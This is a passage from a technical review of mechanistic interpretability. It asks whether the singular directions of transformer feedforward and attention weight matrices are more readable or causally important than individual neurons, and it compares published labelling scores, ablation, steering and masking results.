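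The result depends on that cancellation. With value vectors (2, 1) and (1, 2), each neuron scores a different token higher, but the singular directions point along (1, 1) and (1, −1), and both give the two tokens scores of equal size. In general, if the layer's concepts lie along orthogonal directions, the decomposition finds them when the neurons' amounts of any two concepts are uncorrelated, meaning their products sum to zero over the layer, and each concept has a different total squared amount.

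The third pair of value vectors, (1, 1) and (1, −1), breaks the condition on totals. With the same two tokens, their squared projections sum to 2 along every direction. Both singular values are therefore about 1.41, and any two perpendicular directions are equally valid as singular directions. The numerical routine might return single tokens or an even mixture of them.

Training might push a network towards the favourable arrangement. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, studied this in small networks where the true concept directions were visible. They trained an attention head to respond when one concept appeared in one token and its partner in another. With 100 concepts in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs to detect, the 40 relevant concepts lined up with the head's singular vectors and became nearly orthogonal to the other concepts.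 The researchers think this happens because overlap between concepts causes errors, which training reduces by moving the relevant concepts apart.

They also proved that, for a single pair, the match is exact if the concepts spread evenly through the space. Otherwise, the singular vectors match the concepts after adjusting for the correlations among them. Even with concepts about as uneven as those in GPT-2, the average cosine similarity stayed above 0.75.

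This is a reason to take singular directions seriously in attention. Franco and colleagues decomposed the matrix that a head uses to compare tokens. Like the OV matrix, it has no activation function inside it. In most of their tests, the head had room for all the concepts it needed. When they gave it more concepts than it had room for, some shared directions, although most singular vectors still matched a concept. A feedforward layer does have an activation function, and if the superposition hypothesis is right, it may represent far more concepts than it has dimensions.

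### Nearly equal singular values

Exact ties are rare in trained matrices, but near-ties cause almost the same problem. Suppose the value vectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1). If we increase the first coordinate of both by one per cent, the singular directions are exactly the single tokens. If we lengthen only the first vector by one per cent, the singular directions point along the value vectors, 45 degrees away from the single tokens, and each mixes both tokens equally.

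A reader raised this problem in a comment on Millidge and Black's 2022 post, noting that only the plane spanned by two such directions has a reliable meaning. The reader thought the post's plot for one attention head showed most singular values close to 10 or close to zero, which would make nearly all the head's directions unreliable.

Beren Millidge replied that the plot was misleading because it ran past the 64th singular value, where the values fall to zero, and this drop compressed the other values on the logarithmic scale. When replotted up to the 64th, the values declined roughly exponentially to about 0.6, and Millidge saw none close enough to its neighbour to cause the effect.

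That answers the objection for the head in the plot, but feedforward matrices are a harder case because they have many more singular values. Millidge described these values as following a power law. If σ_j falls in proportion to j^(−a), neighbouring values differ by a fraction of about a/j. With a at one half, the gap is 5 per cent around the tenth direction and 0.5 per cent around the hundredth. The leading directions should therefore be much more stable than the later ones. Mixing between neighbouring directions may partly explain why the token lists become mostly unreadable by about the hundredth. One could check this by adding slight noise to the matrix and seeing which lists stay nearly the same.

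### More concepts than dimensions

Singular directions also fail to recover every concept when a value matrix stores three concepts in two dimensions. For example, three value vectors of length one can be spaced 120 degrees apart, each corresponding to a different token. The decomposition returns at most two directions, so it must miss at least one concept. Those directions are also arbitrary, because the sum of v_i v_iᵀ is 1.5 times the identity matrix, which makes the singular values equal.

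The same holds in higher dimensions. If concepts fill the space evenly, no direction stands out for singular value decomposition to find. In the toy network of Franco and colleagues, 20 concepts in 10 dimensions settled into such an even arrangement when there was no attention head. The singular values of real weight matrices are not equal, so the decomposition does find distinct directions, but they reflect where the packing is uneven.

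One reader of the 2022 post suggested sparse coding instead, which represents each sample with only a few directions from a larger set. The authors said they were already working on it.

Another reader predicted that attention matrices would be easier to read than feedforward ones, because a head's low rank should limit it to a few concepts with little interference. Millidge replied that the method decomposes weights, not activations, and did not necessarily expect weight matrices to be densely packed themselves. This leaves open whether value matrices are. The value vectors of GPT-2 small must overlap, but that might be because many neurons write the same few things.

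### Signs and opposites

The sign of a singular direction is arbitrary. When Millidge and Black deleted one direction and decomposed the edited matrix again, some of the remaining directions had flipped sign, which swapped the top and bottom of their token lists. They had to print both ends of the lists to confirm that the other directions were still there.

The decomposition also discards meaningful signs. A ReLU neuron can only add its value vector, so promoting *fire* is different from suppressing it. But v_i and −v_i make the same contribution to Σ_i v_i v_iᵀ. If one neuron writes (1, 0) to promote *fire* and another writes (−1, 0) to promote *ice*, the decomposition combines them into a single direction with *fire* at one end and *ice* at the other. One reader of the post suspected that the two ends might be a distraction and recommended factorisations that allow only positive amounts,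 of the kind Shafran and colleagues later used for neuron groups.

Two tokens can also appear at opposite ends of a singular direction when no neuron in the layer opposes them. In the drinks example, q_2 has *tea* at one end and *coffee* at the other, even though neither neuron suppresses the other's token. q_2 has to contrast the two because it must be orthogonal to q_1, which promotes both. Millidge and Black's fire and ice direction could have arisen in the same way, so it is weak evidence that the model stores the two as opposites.

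The singular directions don't depend on the signs of the value vectors, which is an advantage for gated neurons because those signs are arbitrary.

### Why the first direction lists common tokens

The first singular direction, with its common and rare tokens, could come from a small component that all the value vectors share. Write each value vector as v_i = μ + δ_i, where μ is the mean and the deviations δ_i add up to zero. For N neurons,

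Σ_i v_i v_iᵀ = N μμᵀ + Σ_i δ_i δ_iᵀ.

The first term grows with the number of neurons and lies along a single direction, while the deviations spread over many. Suppose the deviations in a layer the size of GPT-2 small's have length one and point in random directions. They then contribute about 4 to the sum along an average direction and about 9 along the strongest. If μ has a length of only 0.1, it contributes 3,072 × 0.01, or about 31, along its own direction. The first singular direction will therefore be close to that of μ, although the shared component is barely noticeable in any one neuron.

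The value vectors (2, 1) and (2, −1) show this in miniature. Their mean is (2, 0), and that is the direction of q_1.

The algebra explains why a shared component comes first, but not why that component relates to word frequency. A likely reason is that common tokens are so often correct that a slight push towards them from many neurons improves the model's predictions. The fur texture that Brown found in a vision network's top direction fits this account. The lists of rare tokens can also be informative. In one, a reader of the 2022 post noticed fragments such as *GoldMagikarp*, which researchers only later identified as a glitch token.

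Subtracting the mean before decomposing would remove most of the effect in a model like GPT-2. The layer's output then has a separate term, (Σ_i m_i) μ, which is the mean value vector scaled by the sum of the layer's coefficients. In a gated model, the signs of the neurons are arbitrary, and changing them changes the mean but not the singular directions. A shared axis can therefore dominate even if the mean is zero, and subtracting the mean would not remove it.

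### Latent semantic analysis

Latent semantic analysis faced several of these problems long before anyone applied the decomposition to transformers. Before decomposing the table of word counts, researchers usually leave out the most frequent words and reduce the weight of other common ones, which deals with the frequency direction. The reader who raised the comparison recalled that the resulting dimensions are readable, often at both ends, at least after varimax rotation.

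Varimax rotates the leading singular directions together so that each has a few large scores and many small ones. In the drinks example, the tokens *tea* and *coffee* score (0.89, 0.89) on one singular direction and (0.45, −0.45) on the other. Rotating the two directions by 45 degrees changes the scores to (0.95, 0.32) and (0.32, 0.95), so each direction now mostly promotes one drink. Some mixing remains because the directions are still orthogonal, while the two tokens' embeddings are not.

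If dimensions become readable only after this extra step, the decomposition has found a useful subspace but not the best axes within it. For value matrices, one could rotate a layer's top 40 singular directions in the same way and compare the lists. This would resemble ROTATE's search for high kurtosis, except that the directions would stay orthogonal and within a subspace determined by the layer's weights.

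A direction can have a readable theme just because of how the token embeddings are arranged. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) decomposed the unembedding matrices of GPT-OSS-120B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, with no feedforward layer involved, and found coherent groups of tokens in all three. English spellings from before the nineteenth century dominate Gemma's.

If a singular direction of W_out lay near one of the leading directions of the unembedding matrix, its token list would have a clear theme. The layer would write along that direction, but much of the theme would come from the embeddings. Millidge and Black's random matrices do not control for this, because a random direction seldom lies close to those leading directions. Random mixtures of the leading directions would be a better control.

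### Do large singular values mark the important directions?

Millidge and Black concentrated on the directions with the largest singular values, but singular values differ in size even before training. The Marchenko–Pastur law describes the singular values of large matrices of random numbers. For a matrix with four times as many rows as columns, the usual shape of W_out in an ungated model, the largest singular value should be about three times the smallest.

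Training can push singular values outside this range. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, looked for such values in BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B, and found them both above and below the random range in Pythia's feedforward matrices. They then compared the input-side singular vectors with the principal components of the inputs on real text. For a value matrix, the inputs are the neuron coefficients and the input-side singular vectors are the p_j. In a middle layer of Pythia, the p_j with the largest and smallest singular values matched the principal components more closely than those in between. A close match can make up for a small singular value, because the layer writes σ_j (m·p_j) along q_j.

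Staats and colleagues tested importance directly by deleting a tenth of the singular values at a time from all of Pythia's value matrices and measuring how much worse the model predicted text from books. Deleting the largest tenth did the most damage, as Millidge and Black would expect. But deleting the smallest tenth did more damage than deleting tenths from the middle.

The pattern varies between layers and models. In a later layer of Pythia, the smallest directions of the value matrix did not match the data. In Llama, they matched in one layer and hardly at all in another. The match developed late in Pythia's training. In BERT, deleting the smallest tenth of the directions from nearly all the weight matrices made little difference when fine-tuning on a question-answering task came afterwards, but sharply reduced accuracy when fine-tuning came first. According to the later conference version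 of *Small Singular Values Matter*, the smallest tenth can be the third most influential tenth after fine-tuning.

Franco and colleagues saw something similar in Pythia's attention heads, where the directions that contributed most to which token a head attended to often had some of the smallest singular values. A few directions usually accounted for most of the effect. This concentration disappeared when the researchers randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values fixed, so it depended on the particular directions and not just on the sizes of the singular values.

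The 2022 counts cover only the top 30 or 40 directions, so they leave out those with the smallest singular values. Staats and colleagues did not project the directions with the largest or smallest singular values onto the vocabulary, and they compared the data with the p_j, which are lists of neuron coefficients. The q_j with the smallest singular values may matter to the model and still have unreadable token lists.

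## Whether the published interpretability scores can be compared

We cannot determine by algebra whether the singular directions of a real layer are clearer than its neurons, so someone has to read the token lists and count. Two groups did this in 2022. Geva and colleagues found that about 37 per cent of the top tokens of GPT-2's neurons fitted a pattern. Millidge and Black judged 70 to 80 per cent of the leading singular directions in the later layers highly interpretable. The first figure is a percentage of tokens and the second is a percentage of directions, so they do not show that singular directions are about twice as readable. The studies also differ in most other respects.

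| | Geva and colleagues, neurons | Millidge and Black, hand labels | Millidge and Black, GPT-3 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity counted | Top tokens that fit a pattern | Directions judged interpretable | Directions judged interpretable |
| Threshold | At least 4 of 30 tokens share a pattern | About 70–80% of tokens share one meaning | GPT-3 names a theme and a second prompt accepts it |
| Models | GPT-2 small, WikiLM | GPT-2 medium | GPT-2 small, medium and large |
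| Sampling | 10 random neurons per layer | First 40 directions per layer | First 30 directions per matrix |
| Matrix | W_out | W_in | W_in and W_out |
| Layers | All | All | All |
| Lists read | 120 and 160 | 960 | 4,320 |
| Labellers | Graduate students in language processing | Millidge and Black | GPT-3 |
| Time per list | 8.5 minutes | About 20 seconds | Not reported |
| Random control | Random vectors, labelled the same way | Random matrices, inspected but not counted | None reported |

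Millidge and Black do not report labelling any neurons under either of their protocols. Their figure of 70 to 80 per cent refers to the top 50 directions, but their hand count stopped at 40 and GPT-3's at 30, so the figure seems to be an overall impression rather than the result of either count.

### Converting tokens into directions

The published average of 37 per cent is compatible with anywhere from 0 to about 52 per cent of neurons passing a 70 per cent threshold. The average means that about 11 of a neuron's top 30 tokens fit a pattern, while a neuron would need 21 tokens with the same theme to pass. If every neuron had exactly 11 fitting tokens, none would pass. The pass rate would reach its maximum if about 52 per cent of neurons had exactly 21 fitting tokens and the rest had none.

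The range is wider for single layers. In GPT-2, the share of fitting tokens varied from about 20 per cent in some layers to 65 per cent in others. In a layer at 65 per cent, anywhere from none to 93 per cent of the neurons could pass.

We can also convert the pass rate for singular directions into a share of tokens. If 75 per cent of directions pass, and each of those has at least 70 per cent of its top tokens on one theme, then at least 52.5 per cent of all the top tokens fit a theme. That is well above GPT-2's average for neurons but below the figure for its most readable layer. Millidge and Black's estimate covers only the later layers, so it should be compared with neurons from similar layers, and we cannot tell from the published numbers which would score higher.

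Geva and colleagues published one complete annotation, which can be checked against both rules. The annotator assigned 24 of a WikiLM neuron's 30 tokens to the theme of positions and directions. That is 80 per cent, which would pass Millidge and Black's threshold. But the 24 include *Then*, *Past* and *prior*, which are about time, as well as *north* and *upperparts*. Millidge and Black rejected themes that were too broad to name, so they might have rejected this one.

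Annotators gave every token a pattern number, so their spreadsheets could be used to count the neurons with 21 tokens in one pattern, but the paper reports only averages. Recounting the old labels would be the easiest way to make the two studies more comparable, although it would not change how broadly the annotators defined their patterns.

### Rules that change the ranking

A comparison can reverse depending on whether lists of common words count as readable. In GPT-2, the patterns that Geva and colleagues labelled covered 46 per cent of the top tokens for complete layer outputs and 37 per cent for neurons. Neurons were far ahead only when the researchers left out patterns made of function words and punctuation. In WikiLM, neurons were ahead with or without those patterns.

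The same choice affects singular directions. When judging by hand, Millidge and Black usually rejected the first direction's list of common or rare tokens, but their prompt encouraged GPT-3 to accept it. This affects only one direction in 40, or one in 30, so it cannot account for much of the overall score. The choice could matter more if common tokens also fill the lists of later directions.

Geva and colleagues used their layer outputs to argue that combining neurons makes them harder to read. They accept that combinations of value vectors might have their own meanings, but say that there are too many to search and that the sums are less interpretable than their parts. Both reasons are weak objections to singular directions. Singular value decomposition picks out a limited set of combinations, so there is no need to search them all. Singular directions also differ from layer outputs in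 combining neurons by how their value vectors line up, not by which neurons fire on one text.

The vocabulary also affects the score. WikiLM's tokens are whole words, while many of GPT-2's are fragments such as *parency* and *iquette*, which are harder to place in a theme. Geva and colleagues warn that their approach may depend on how a model splits text into tokens. WikiLM's higher score, 55 per cent against GPT-2's 37 per cent, therefore doesn't necessarily mean that its neurons are more coherent. Millidge and Black tested only models with GPT-2's vocabulary, so their singular directions are best compared with GPT-2's neurons.

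Labellers must also choose which end of the token list to read. Geva and colleagues scored only the top tokens. Millidge and Black displayed both ends of their singular directions but do not say whether a theme at either end was enough for a direction to count as interpretable. If it was, the score might be much higher. If each end had a 50 per cent chance of showing a theme, independently of the other, 75 per cent of directions would have a theme at one or both ends. In practice the two ends often concern the same broad subject, so they are not independent and the increase would be smaller. If the labellers read only one end, the score would be too low, because the numerical routine sets the sign of each direction arbitrarily and a readable list may be at the end they ignored. Labelling each end as a separate list would avoid both problems, for both neurons and directions.

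### Themes that labellers invent

People who look for a theme in 30 words will sometimes find one by chance. The main strength of Geva and colleagues' protocol is that they measured how often this happens, but the measurement is rough. Their random baseline seems to come from only ten vectors per model. At about half a pattern per vector, GPT-2's baseline of 16 per cent comes from roughly five patterns, each covering about ten tokens, so one pattern more or fewer would move it by about three percentage points. The gap between 16 and 37 per cent is too large to be explained by this imprecision, but the baseline would be of little use for judging a small difference between neurons and singular directions.

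The time spent on each list could raise or lower the scores. Geva and colleagues asked annotators to search the web for unfamiliar words, and mention patterns that take specialist knowledge to spot, such as villages in Europe near rivers. Someone who spends 20 seconds on a list will miss most of these. But a quick reader may also accept a list because five or six striking words share a theme, without checking that the others do. Millidge and Black also knew that every list came from a singular direction and hoped to find it readable.

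Language models also invent themes, and how often GPT-3 did so depended on the examples in its prompt. Having GPT-3 check its own answer is a weak safeguard because the checking prompt shows the same words that the theme came from. SAEBench's test is a stronger safeguard because an invented description should fail it. The judge must use the description to predict activations on held-out texts, as *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes.

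Token lists could be given the same kind of test. A labeller could name a theme from the tokens ranked first, third, fifth and so on, then try to pick out the second, fourth and sixth from a set that includes decoys. None of the scores in the table comes from such a test. One reader of the 2022 post pointed out that topic models also produce lists of related words, and that researchers in that field have developed ways to evaluate them.

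How researchers write the descriptions affects the result, even with held-out texts. Avrahamy and colleagues scored the same SAE features with two sets of descriptions. One set, from the public database Neuronpedia, used only texts that activate the feature. The other also used the feature's top tokens.

| Model and layer | Faithfulness, texts only | Faithfulness, texts and tokens | Completeness, texts only | Completeness, texts and tokens |
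|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, 4 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 18 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 18 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 22 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.40 |

Descriptions that used the tokens scored higher on faithfulness and lower on completeness in every layer. Both sets described the same features, so differences of up to 0.07 came from the descriptions alone. Different language models wrote the two sets, so the tokens may not be the only cause. A difference of this size between neurons and singular directions would mean little if two research teams had described them in different ways.

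A list can also be coherent and still describe its direction badly. *From Weights to Concepts* tests this on singular vectors from CLIP's attention heads, describing each vector with a set of short phrases. GPT-5-mini rated how well the phrases in each set went together, from 1 to 5, and the researchers measured how closely a combination of the phrases could reproduce the vector. Taking the phrases most similar to the vector, which is close to what a token list does, gave highly coherent sets that reproduced the vector poorly, and adding more phrases hardly helped. An algorithm that chose phrases to reproduce the vector matched it much more closely, but its sets were less coherent.

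Phrases that are all close to the same vector tend to be close to one another, so they look like a theme. In the paper's example, a vector for "a red apple" might get a list of apples or a list of red things, and either list would look clear while leaving out half the meaning. The same should apply to neurons, so this does not favour them or singular directions, but a high readability score for either is partly a result of sorting tokens by similarity.

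### How readability changes with rank

Readability declines after the first few singular directions in the hand labels but stays flat up to the thirtieth in GPT-3's labels. This disagreement matters because Millidge and Black read only the leading directions, and generalising from those requires knowing how quickly the lists get worse. GPT-3's flat line might mean that the decline starts after the thirtieth direction, or that GPT-3 reports a theme in most lists, readable or not. The second explanation cannot fully account for the flat line, since GPT-3 passed fewer lists in the early layers. Running the prompts on the 500th direction of each matrix would help to distinguish between these explanations, because people find most lists unreadable well before that point.

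If the hand labels are right, the sampling method makes a large difference to the score. Suppose 75 per cent of the first 100 directions in a GPT-2 medium layer are readable, and 10 per cent of the other 924 are. Labelling the first 40 would give a score of 75 per cent, while labelling a random sample, as Geva and colleagues did with neurons, would give about 16 per cent.

Singular directions have a natural order, which is one of their advantages, so a comparison that required random sampling would be unfair. But neurons can be ranked too, for example by vocabulary kurtosis. The 40 highest-ranked neurons in a layer would probably be much more readable than 40 random ones, and they would be a better match for the first 40 singular directions.

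### How much of the layer the lists describe

GPT-2 medium has 98,304 feedforward neurons, and Millidge and Black labelled 960 directions by hand. If half of each were readable, there would be about 49,000 readable neurons and 480 readable directions, or 20 per layer. Many of the neurons would have similar themes, so they would cover less than 100 times as many distinct themes as the directions. Still, 20 directions can hardly cover everything that a layer of 4,096 neurons promotes.

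Each leading singular direction accounts for more of the matrix than a typical neuron. This can be measured by the sum of the squared weights, which equals the sum of the squared singular values. On average, 40 of the 4,096 neurons account for about 1 per cent of that sum. Forty of the 1,024 singular directions would account for about 4 per cent if all the singular values were equal, and the first 40 account for more because their singular values are the largest. If we assume that the singular values fall in inverse proportion to the square root of their rank, the first 40 account for about 57 per cent, but a slower decline would give a much lower figure.

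Someone with an afternoon to study a layer may learn more from its first 40 singular directions than from 40 random neurons, even if the two sets are equally readable. A full inventory requires the neurons or some other large set. Reading all of GPT-2 medium's neurons at 8.5 minutes each would take one person nearly 14,000 hours, so in practice a language model would have to do it, which would introduce biases.

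### Attempts at a common protocol

No published study appears to score the neurons, the singular directions and random rotations of one value matrix under a single protocol, although an appendix could easily contain such a comparison. Several studies compare some of these.

The nearest comparison is in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023). The paper compares SAE features with four alternatives in the residual stream of a small model, Pythia-70M: the stream's own axes, random directions, and the directions found by PCA and by independent component analysis (ICA), the technique behind FastICA. It scores 150 directions of each kind.

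GPT-4 wrote a description of each direction from five text fragments that strongly activated it. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the activation at every token in ten other fragments, half strongly activating and half random. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. The first five SAE features in layer 1 scored between −0.11 and 0.57, averaging about 0.31. A feature described as "legal terms and court case references" scored only 0.19, which shows that a clear description can still predict activations poorly.

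On average, SAE features scored well above the alternatives in the early layers. ICA was the best of the alternatives and matched the SAE by layer 4. In the last layer, the SAE had almost no advantage. Random directions did as well as the residual stream's own axes, as expected if those axes are arbitrary. The averages appear only in a chart. When Cunningham and colleagues used only random fragments for the prediction step, all the scores fell substantially, though SAE features stayed ahead.

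PCA's poor scores are weak evidence that singular directions may also score poorly. The evidence is indirect because PCA works on activations, while the singular value decomposition is applied to weights. The test also scores what activates a direction, not which tokens the direction promotes. Token lists are clearest in late layers, where Cunningham and colleagues note that features are often best explained by their effect on the output, which GPT-4 was not shown.

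Many features of the SAEs trained on feedforward layers scored higher than neurons, but many others never fired. In a dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half the features might be active enough to be scored. An average over the scored features leaves out the failed ones, much as a count of the first 40 singular directions leaves out the other 984.

Work on image models offers two more partial comparisons. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) used one automatic index to score neurons, SAE features and directions found by K-means, a standard clustering algorithm. The K-means directions scored highest, followed by SAE features and then neurons. *The SVD of Convolutional Weights* cites a study by Bau and colleagues in which the neurons of image networks were more meaningful than random rotations of them. This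 supports the argument that the activation function makes neurons special, but singular directions are not a random rotation, so they could still do better than neurons.

*From Weights to Concepts* rates singular vectors but not neurons, and leaves feedforward layers to future work. Manvi and Tajreen compared neurons with singular directions in one set of layers, but they measured how much of the layer's output lay along each and did not test whether people could interpret them.

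A direct test would need two kinds of random rotation. The first rotates the neurons of a layer, which gives random mixtures of its value vectors. If these mixtures were as readable as the neurons, the activation function would not be what makes neurons readable. The second rotates the first 40 singular directions among themselves, which gives 40 other orthogonal directions in the same subspace of the residual stream. If these were as readable as the originals, the subspace would be readable, but the singular directions would not be special within it.

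The experiment would be small. A researcher would need about 60 lists of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between pass rates of 50 and 75 per cent at the 5 per cent significance level. Neurons, singular directions and the two rotations would be shuffled together, for a total of 240 lists. Reading them would take 34 hours at the pace of the 2022 annotators.

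## Whether readable directions predict what the model does

Better labelling could show which token lists are clearer, but not which directions the model relies on. A direction's effect on a prediction may be small or large whether or not anyone can read its token list. Researchers test for that effect by changing something inside the running model and observing what happens to its output.

### Ablation, steering and masking

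Ablation removes a component, for example by setting a neuron's coefficient to zero or by deleting a singular direction, as Millidge and Black did with "fire". If a prediction then gets worse, it depended on that component in some way. But the neuron's coefficient may never be zero on such texts, so researchers often replace it with its average or with its value on a different text.

The choice between zeroing neurons and replacing their coefficients can change the conclusion. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, two-option questions about capital cities. Zeroing 12 selected neurons cut the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons made almost no difference. Replacing the selected neurons' coefficients with those from other capital questions also made almost no difference,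 because the coefficients hardly varied between questions. The model relied on the 12 neurons, but Yavuz found no evidence that they carried information about the particular city.

In steering experiments, researchers add a multiple of a direction to the residual stream, or scale a coefficient, and check which tokens become more likely. This is the most direct test of a token list. The toxicity test with ten value vectors was an example, and Avrahamy and colleagues ran the test in reverse by removing channels from value vectors. Steering shows what a direction can do, but sometimes at strengths the model never reaches on its own.

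Masking deals with many components at once. An algorithm learns a number between 0 and 1 for each one and is designed to switch off as many as possible without changing the model's predictions. The remaining components are enough to reproduce the behaviour, but a different set might have worked equally well.

### Small sets of neurons

The best causal evidence for neurons comes from the subject–verb agreement experiments of Arora and colleagues, in which about 200 neurons reproduced the preference of Llama 3.1 8B for the right verb. They scored each set of neurons by its faithfulness,

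F = (D_kept − D_none) / (D_all − D_none),

where D is the right verb's average lead over the wrong one. D_all is the lead in the full model, D_kept is the lead when only the chosen neurons keep their own coefficients, and D_none is the lead when every neuron has its average coefficient. A second score, completeness, uses the same formula but fixes the chosen neurons at their averages and leaves the others alone. It should be close to zero.

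Suppose the lead is 4 in the full model, 0 with every neuron averaged out and 3.6 with only the chosen neurons intact. Faithfulness is then 0.9. If the lead is still 3 with the chosen neurons averaged out, completeness is 0.75, so the model has another way to pick the right verb. The 200 neurons in Llama scored almost perfectly on both measures. A neuron chosen at two token positions counts as two, so the number of distinct neurons may be lower. In Gemma-2-2B, the researchers again needed about a hundredth as many neurons as output coordinates.

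Arora and colleagues then studied how the instruction-tuned version of Llama answers questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They traced 257 neurons with a large estimated effect on the answer, picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, and sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They multiplied each group's coefficients by a constant between −4 and 4. Every group except "state" changed the model's top answer, and the changes matched the labels. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capitals of other states. Changing a single neuron in layer 23 turned the answer from the capital into the state in most of the 50 questions.

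A single neuron can therefore have a strong and understandable effect on the output. But the experiment doesn't test token lists, because the descriptions came from texts that activate the neurons rather than from their value vectors. The descriptions also weren't always helpful. One of the most influential neurons in the agreement task has an automatic label about the Portuguese word *podem*. The researchers had to look at its texts to see that strongly negative coefficients go with plural subjects in English.

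Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, used both causal tests and the vocabulary projection to study arithmetic in three Llama-3 models. They gave the models sums written as symbols, as word problems and as Python code. They ranked neurons in the later layers by how much the answer changed when they replaced a neuron's coefficient with one from another prompt, and kept those that ranked highly in all three formats.

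The researchers found that these shared neurons were sufficient by replacing all the other late-layer neurons with their averages, and that they were necessary by replacing only the shared ones. Attention heads and early layers stayed intact, so the sufficiency result applies only to the late feedforward layers. When a model got an arithmetic problem right in one format and wrong in another, copying the shared neurons' coefficients from the successful run into the failed one corrected over 97 per cent of the failures in addition and subtraction.

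Naganna and colleagues used projections onto the vocabulary to identify which results a neuron promotes, such as numbers in a certain range or with a certain remainder. A neuron tended to have the same role in all three formats. This is encouraging for token reading, but the researchers chose the neurons by their effects, not by reading token lists, and classified them afterwards.

Other sets of neurons may also reproduce the same behaviour. Yavuz tested this with two-step questions, including one whose answer is *Scar* but which requires the model to work out *Simba* first. Copying 12 neurons' coefficients from the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" made the model prefer *Simba*. Across three small models, this kind of edit switched the preference in 28 of 32 cases.

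Yavuz then tried every subset of the 12. A few neurons were often enough to switch the preference, and in 17 of the 28 cases two subsets with no neurons in common each did so. Copying coefficients from an unrelated two-step question also removed most of the right answer's lead, so part of the effect was general disruption. If two separate groups of neurons can each produce the same change, finding a small set of neurons that works does not rule out a small set of singular directions that also works.

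### Masks over singular directions

In *Beyond Components* (NeurIPS 2025), Ahmad, Joshi and Modi looked for such sets in GPT-2 small. They decomposed both feedforward matrices in every layer, as well as every attention head's OV matrix and its QK matrix, which determines which tokens the head attends to.

They then learned a switch s_j between 0 and 1 for every singular direction. For a value matrix, leaving out the bias, the masked output is

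Σ_j σ_j [s_j (m·p_j) + (1 − s_j)(m′·p_j)] q_j,

where m is the list of neuron coefficients on the prompt and m′ is the list on an altered prompt with a different answer. Switching a direction off therefore doesn't delete it, but gives it the strength it has on the altered prompt. The training penalises the total of the switches, as well as any difference between the masked model's predictions and the original's.

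The researchers used three tasks with a predictable next token:

- Indirect object: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with *Mary*.
- Later year: "The treaty lasted from the year 1314 to the year 13" should continue with a number above 14.
- Pronoun: "So David is a really great friend, isn't" should continue with *he*.

The table shows how many directions were kept and how closely the masked model matched the original. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two models make identical predictions. Exact match appears to be the share of prompts on which both models rank the same token first.

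| Task | Directions kept | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked | Accuracy, original | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 8.7% | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Later year | 4.8% | 0.23 | Not reported | Not reported | 0.33 |
| Pronoun | 3.2% | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.86 |

The masks preserve the model's behaviour best on pronouns. On the year task, the masked and original models agree only a third of the time. The masked model's answers may still be correct, since many years are acceptable, but without an accuracy figure, the paper's claim that the loss was minimal is hard to accept.

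These small percentages still amount to many directions. GPT-2 small has about 37,000 singular directions across these matrices, so the masks kept roughly 3,200, 1,800 and 1,200. These counts can't be compared with the 200 neurons in Llama because the models, tasks and removal methods all differ.

Ahmad and colleagues report that their selected directions preserved the model's predictions much better than random directions or those with the largest singular values. This is more evidence against judging a direction's importance by its singular value. The result does not show that singular directions work better than neurons, because Ahmad and colleagues did not train the same masks on neuron coefficients.

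Masks over neurons might do about as well as masks over singular directions. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, applied one masking method to several sets of directions. The method learns a sparse mask that best matches some variable in the model's computation (*From Directions to Regions*, 2026). Masks over principal components or SAE features generally did no better than masks over the ordinary coordinates of the model's hidden vectors. Those experiments did not involve value matrices, but they suggest that a learned mask can find a useful subset of almost any set of directions. Testing masks over neurons and over randomly rotated directions would show how much of the result in GPT-2 small depends on the singular directions themselves.

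### Directions for "he" and "she"

The clearest examples in *Beyond Components* come from attention heads. Ahmad and colleagues read the singular directions of the OV matrices as tokens and found that several had pronouns among their top tokens. They then measured each direction's average response to prompts about men and women. Multiplying this response by the singular value gives how much the head writes along that direction.

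| Layer and head | Top tokens | Singular value | Response, "he" prompts | Response, "she" prompts | Learned switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 9, head 7 | *His*, *his*, *He* | 8.87 | 0.115 | −0.453 | 1.00 |
| Layer 10, head 9 | *her*, *she*, *She* | 9.15 | −0.273 | 0.652 | 1.00 |
| Layer 11, head 7 | *herself*, *Her*, *her* | 22.07 | 0.755 | 0.774 | 0.00001 |

The direction in layer 9 mainly pushes masculine words down when the subject is a woman. The model writes about −4.0 along it on "she" prompts, compared with an average of about 1.0 on "he" prompts, where it slightly promotes masculine words. The direction's top tokens correctly suggest that it relates to masculine words, but they don't show which end of it the model uses more.

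The direction in layer 11 has a clear feminine list and the largest singular value of the three, but the mask turned it off. It responds almost equally to both kinds of prompt, writing about 17 units towards feminine words in each case, so it cannot help the model choose between *he* and *she*. Its mask value is near zero because the response on the altered prompt works just as well. A low mask value means only that a direction does not distinguish between the two prompts. Setting the response to zero might still have a large effect, as it did for the 12 neurons in the capital-city experiment.

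To test the pronoun directions causally, Ahmad and colleagues replaced the responses of the gendered directions with their averages for the opposite gender and added the resulting change to the final residual stream. This switched 83.5 per cent of the model's *he* predictions to *she* on "he" prompts, but only 4.7 per cent of its *she* predictions to *he* on "she" prompts. Doubling the change raised the figures to 100 and 67 per cent, and multiplying it by five switched every prediction in both groups.

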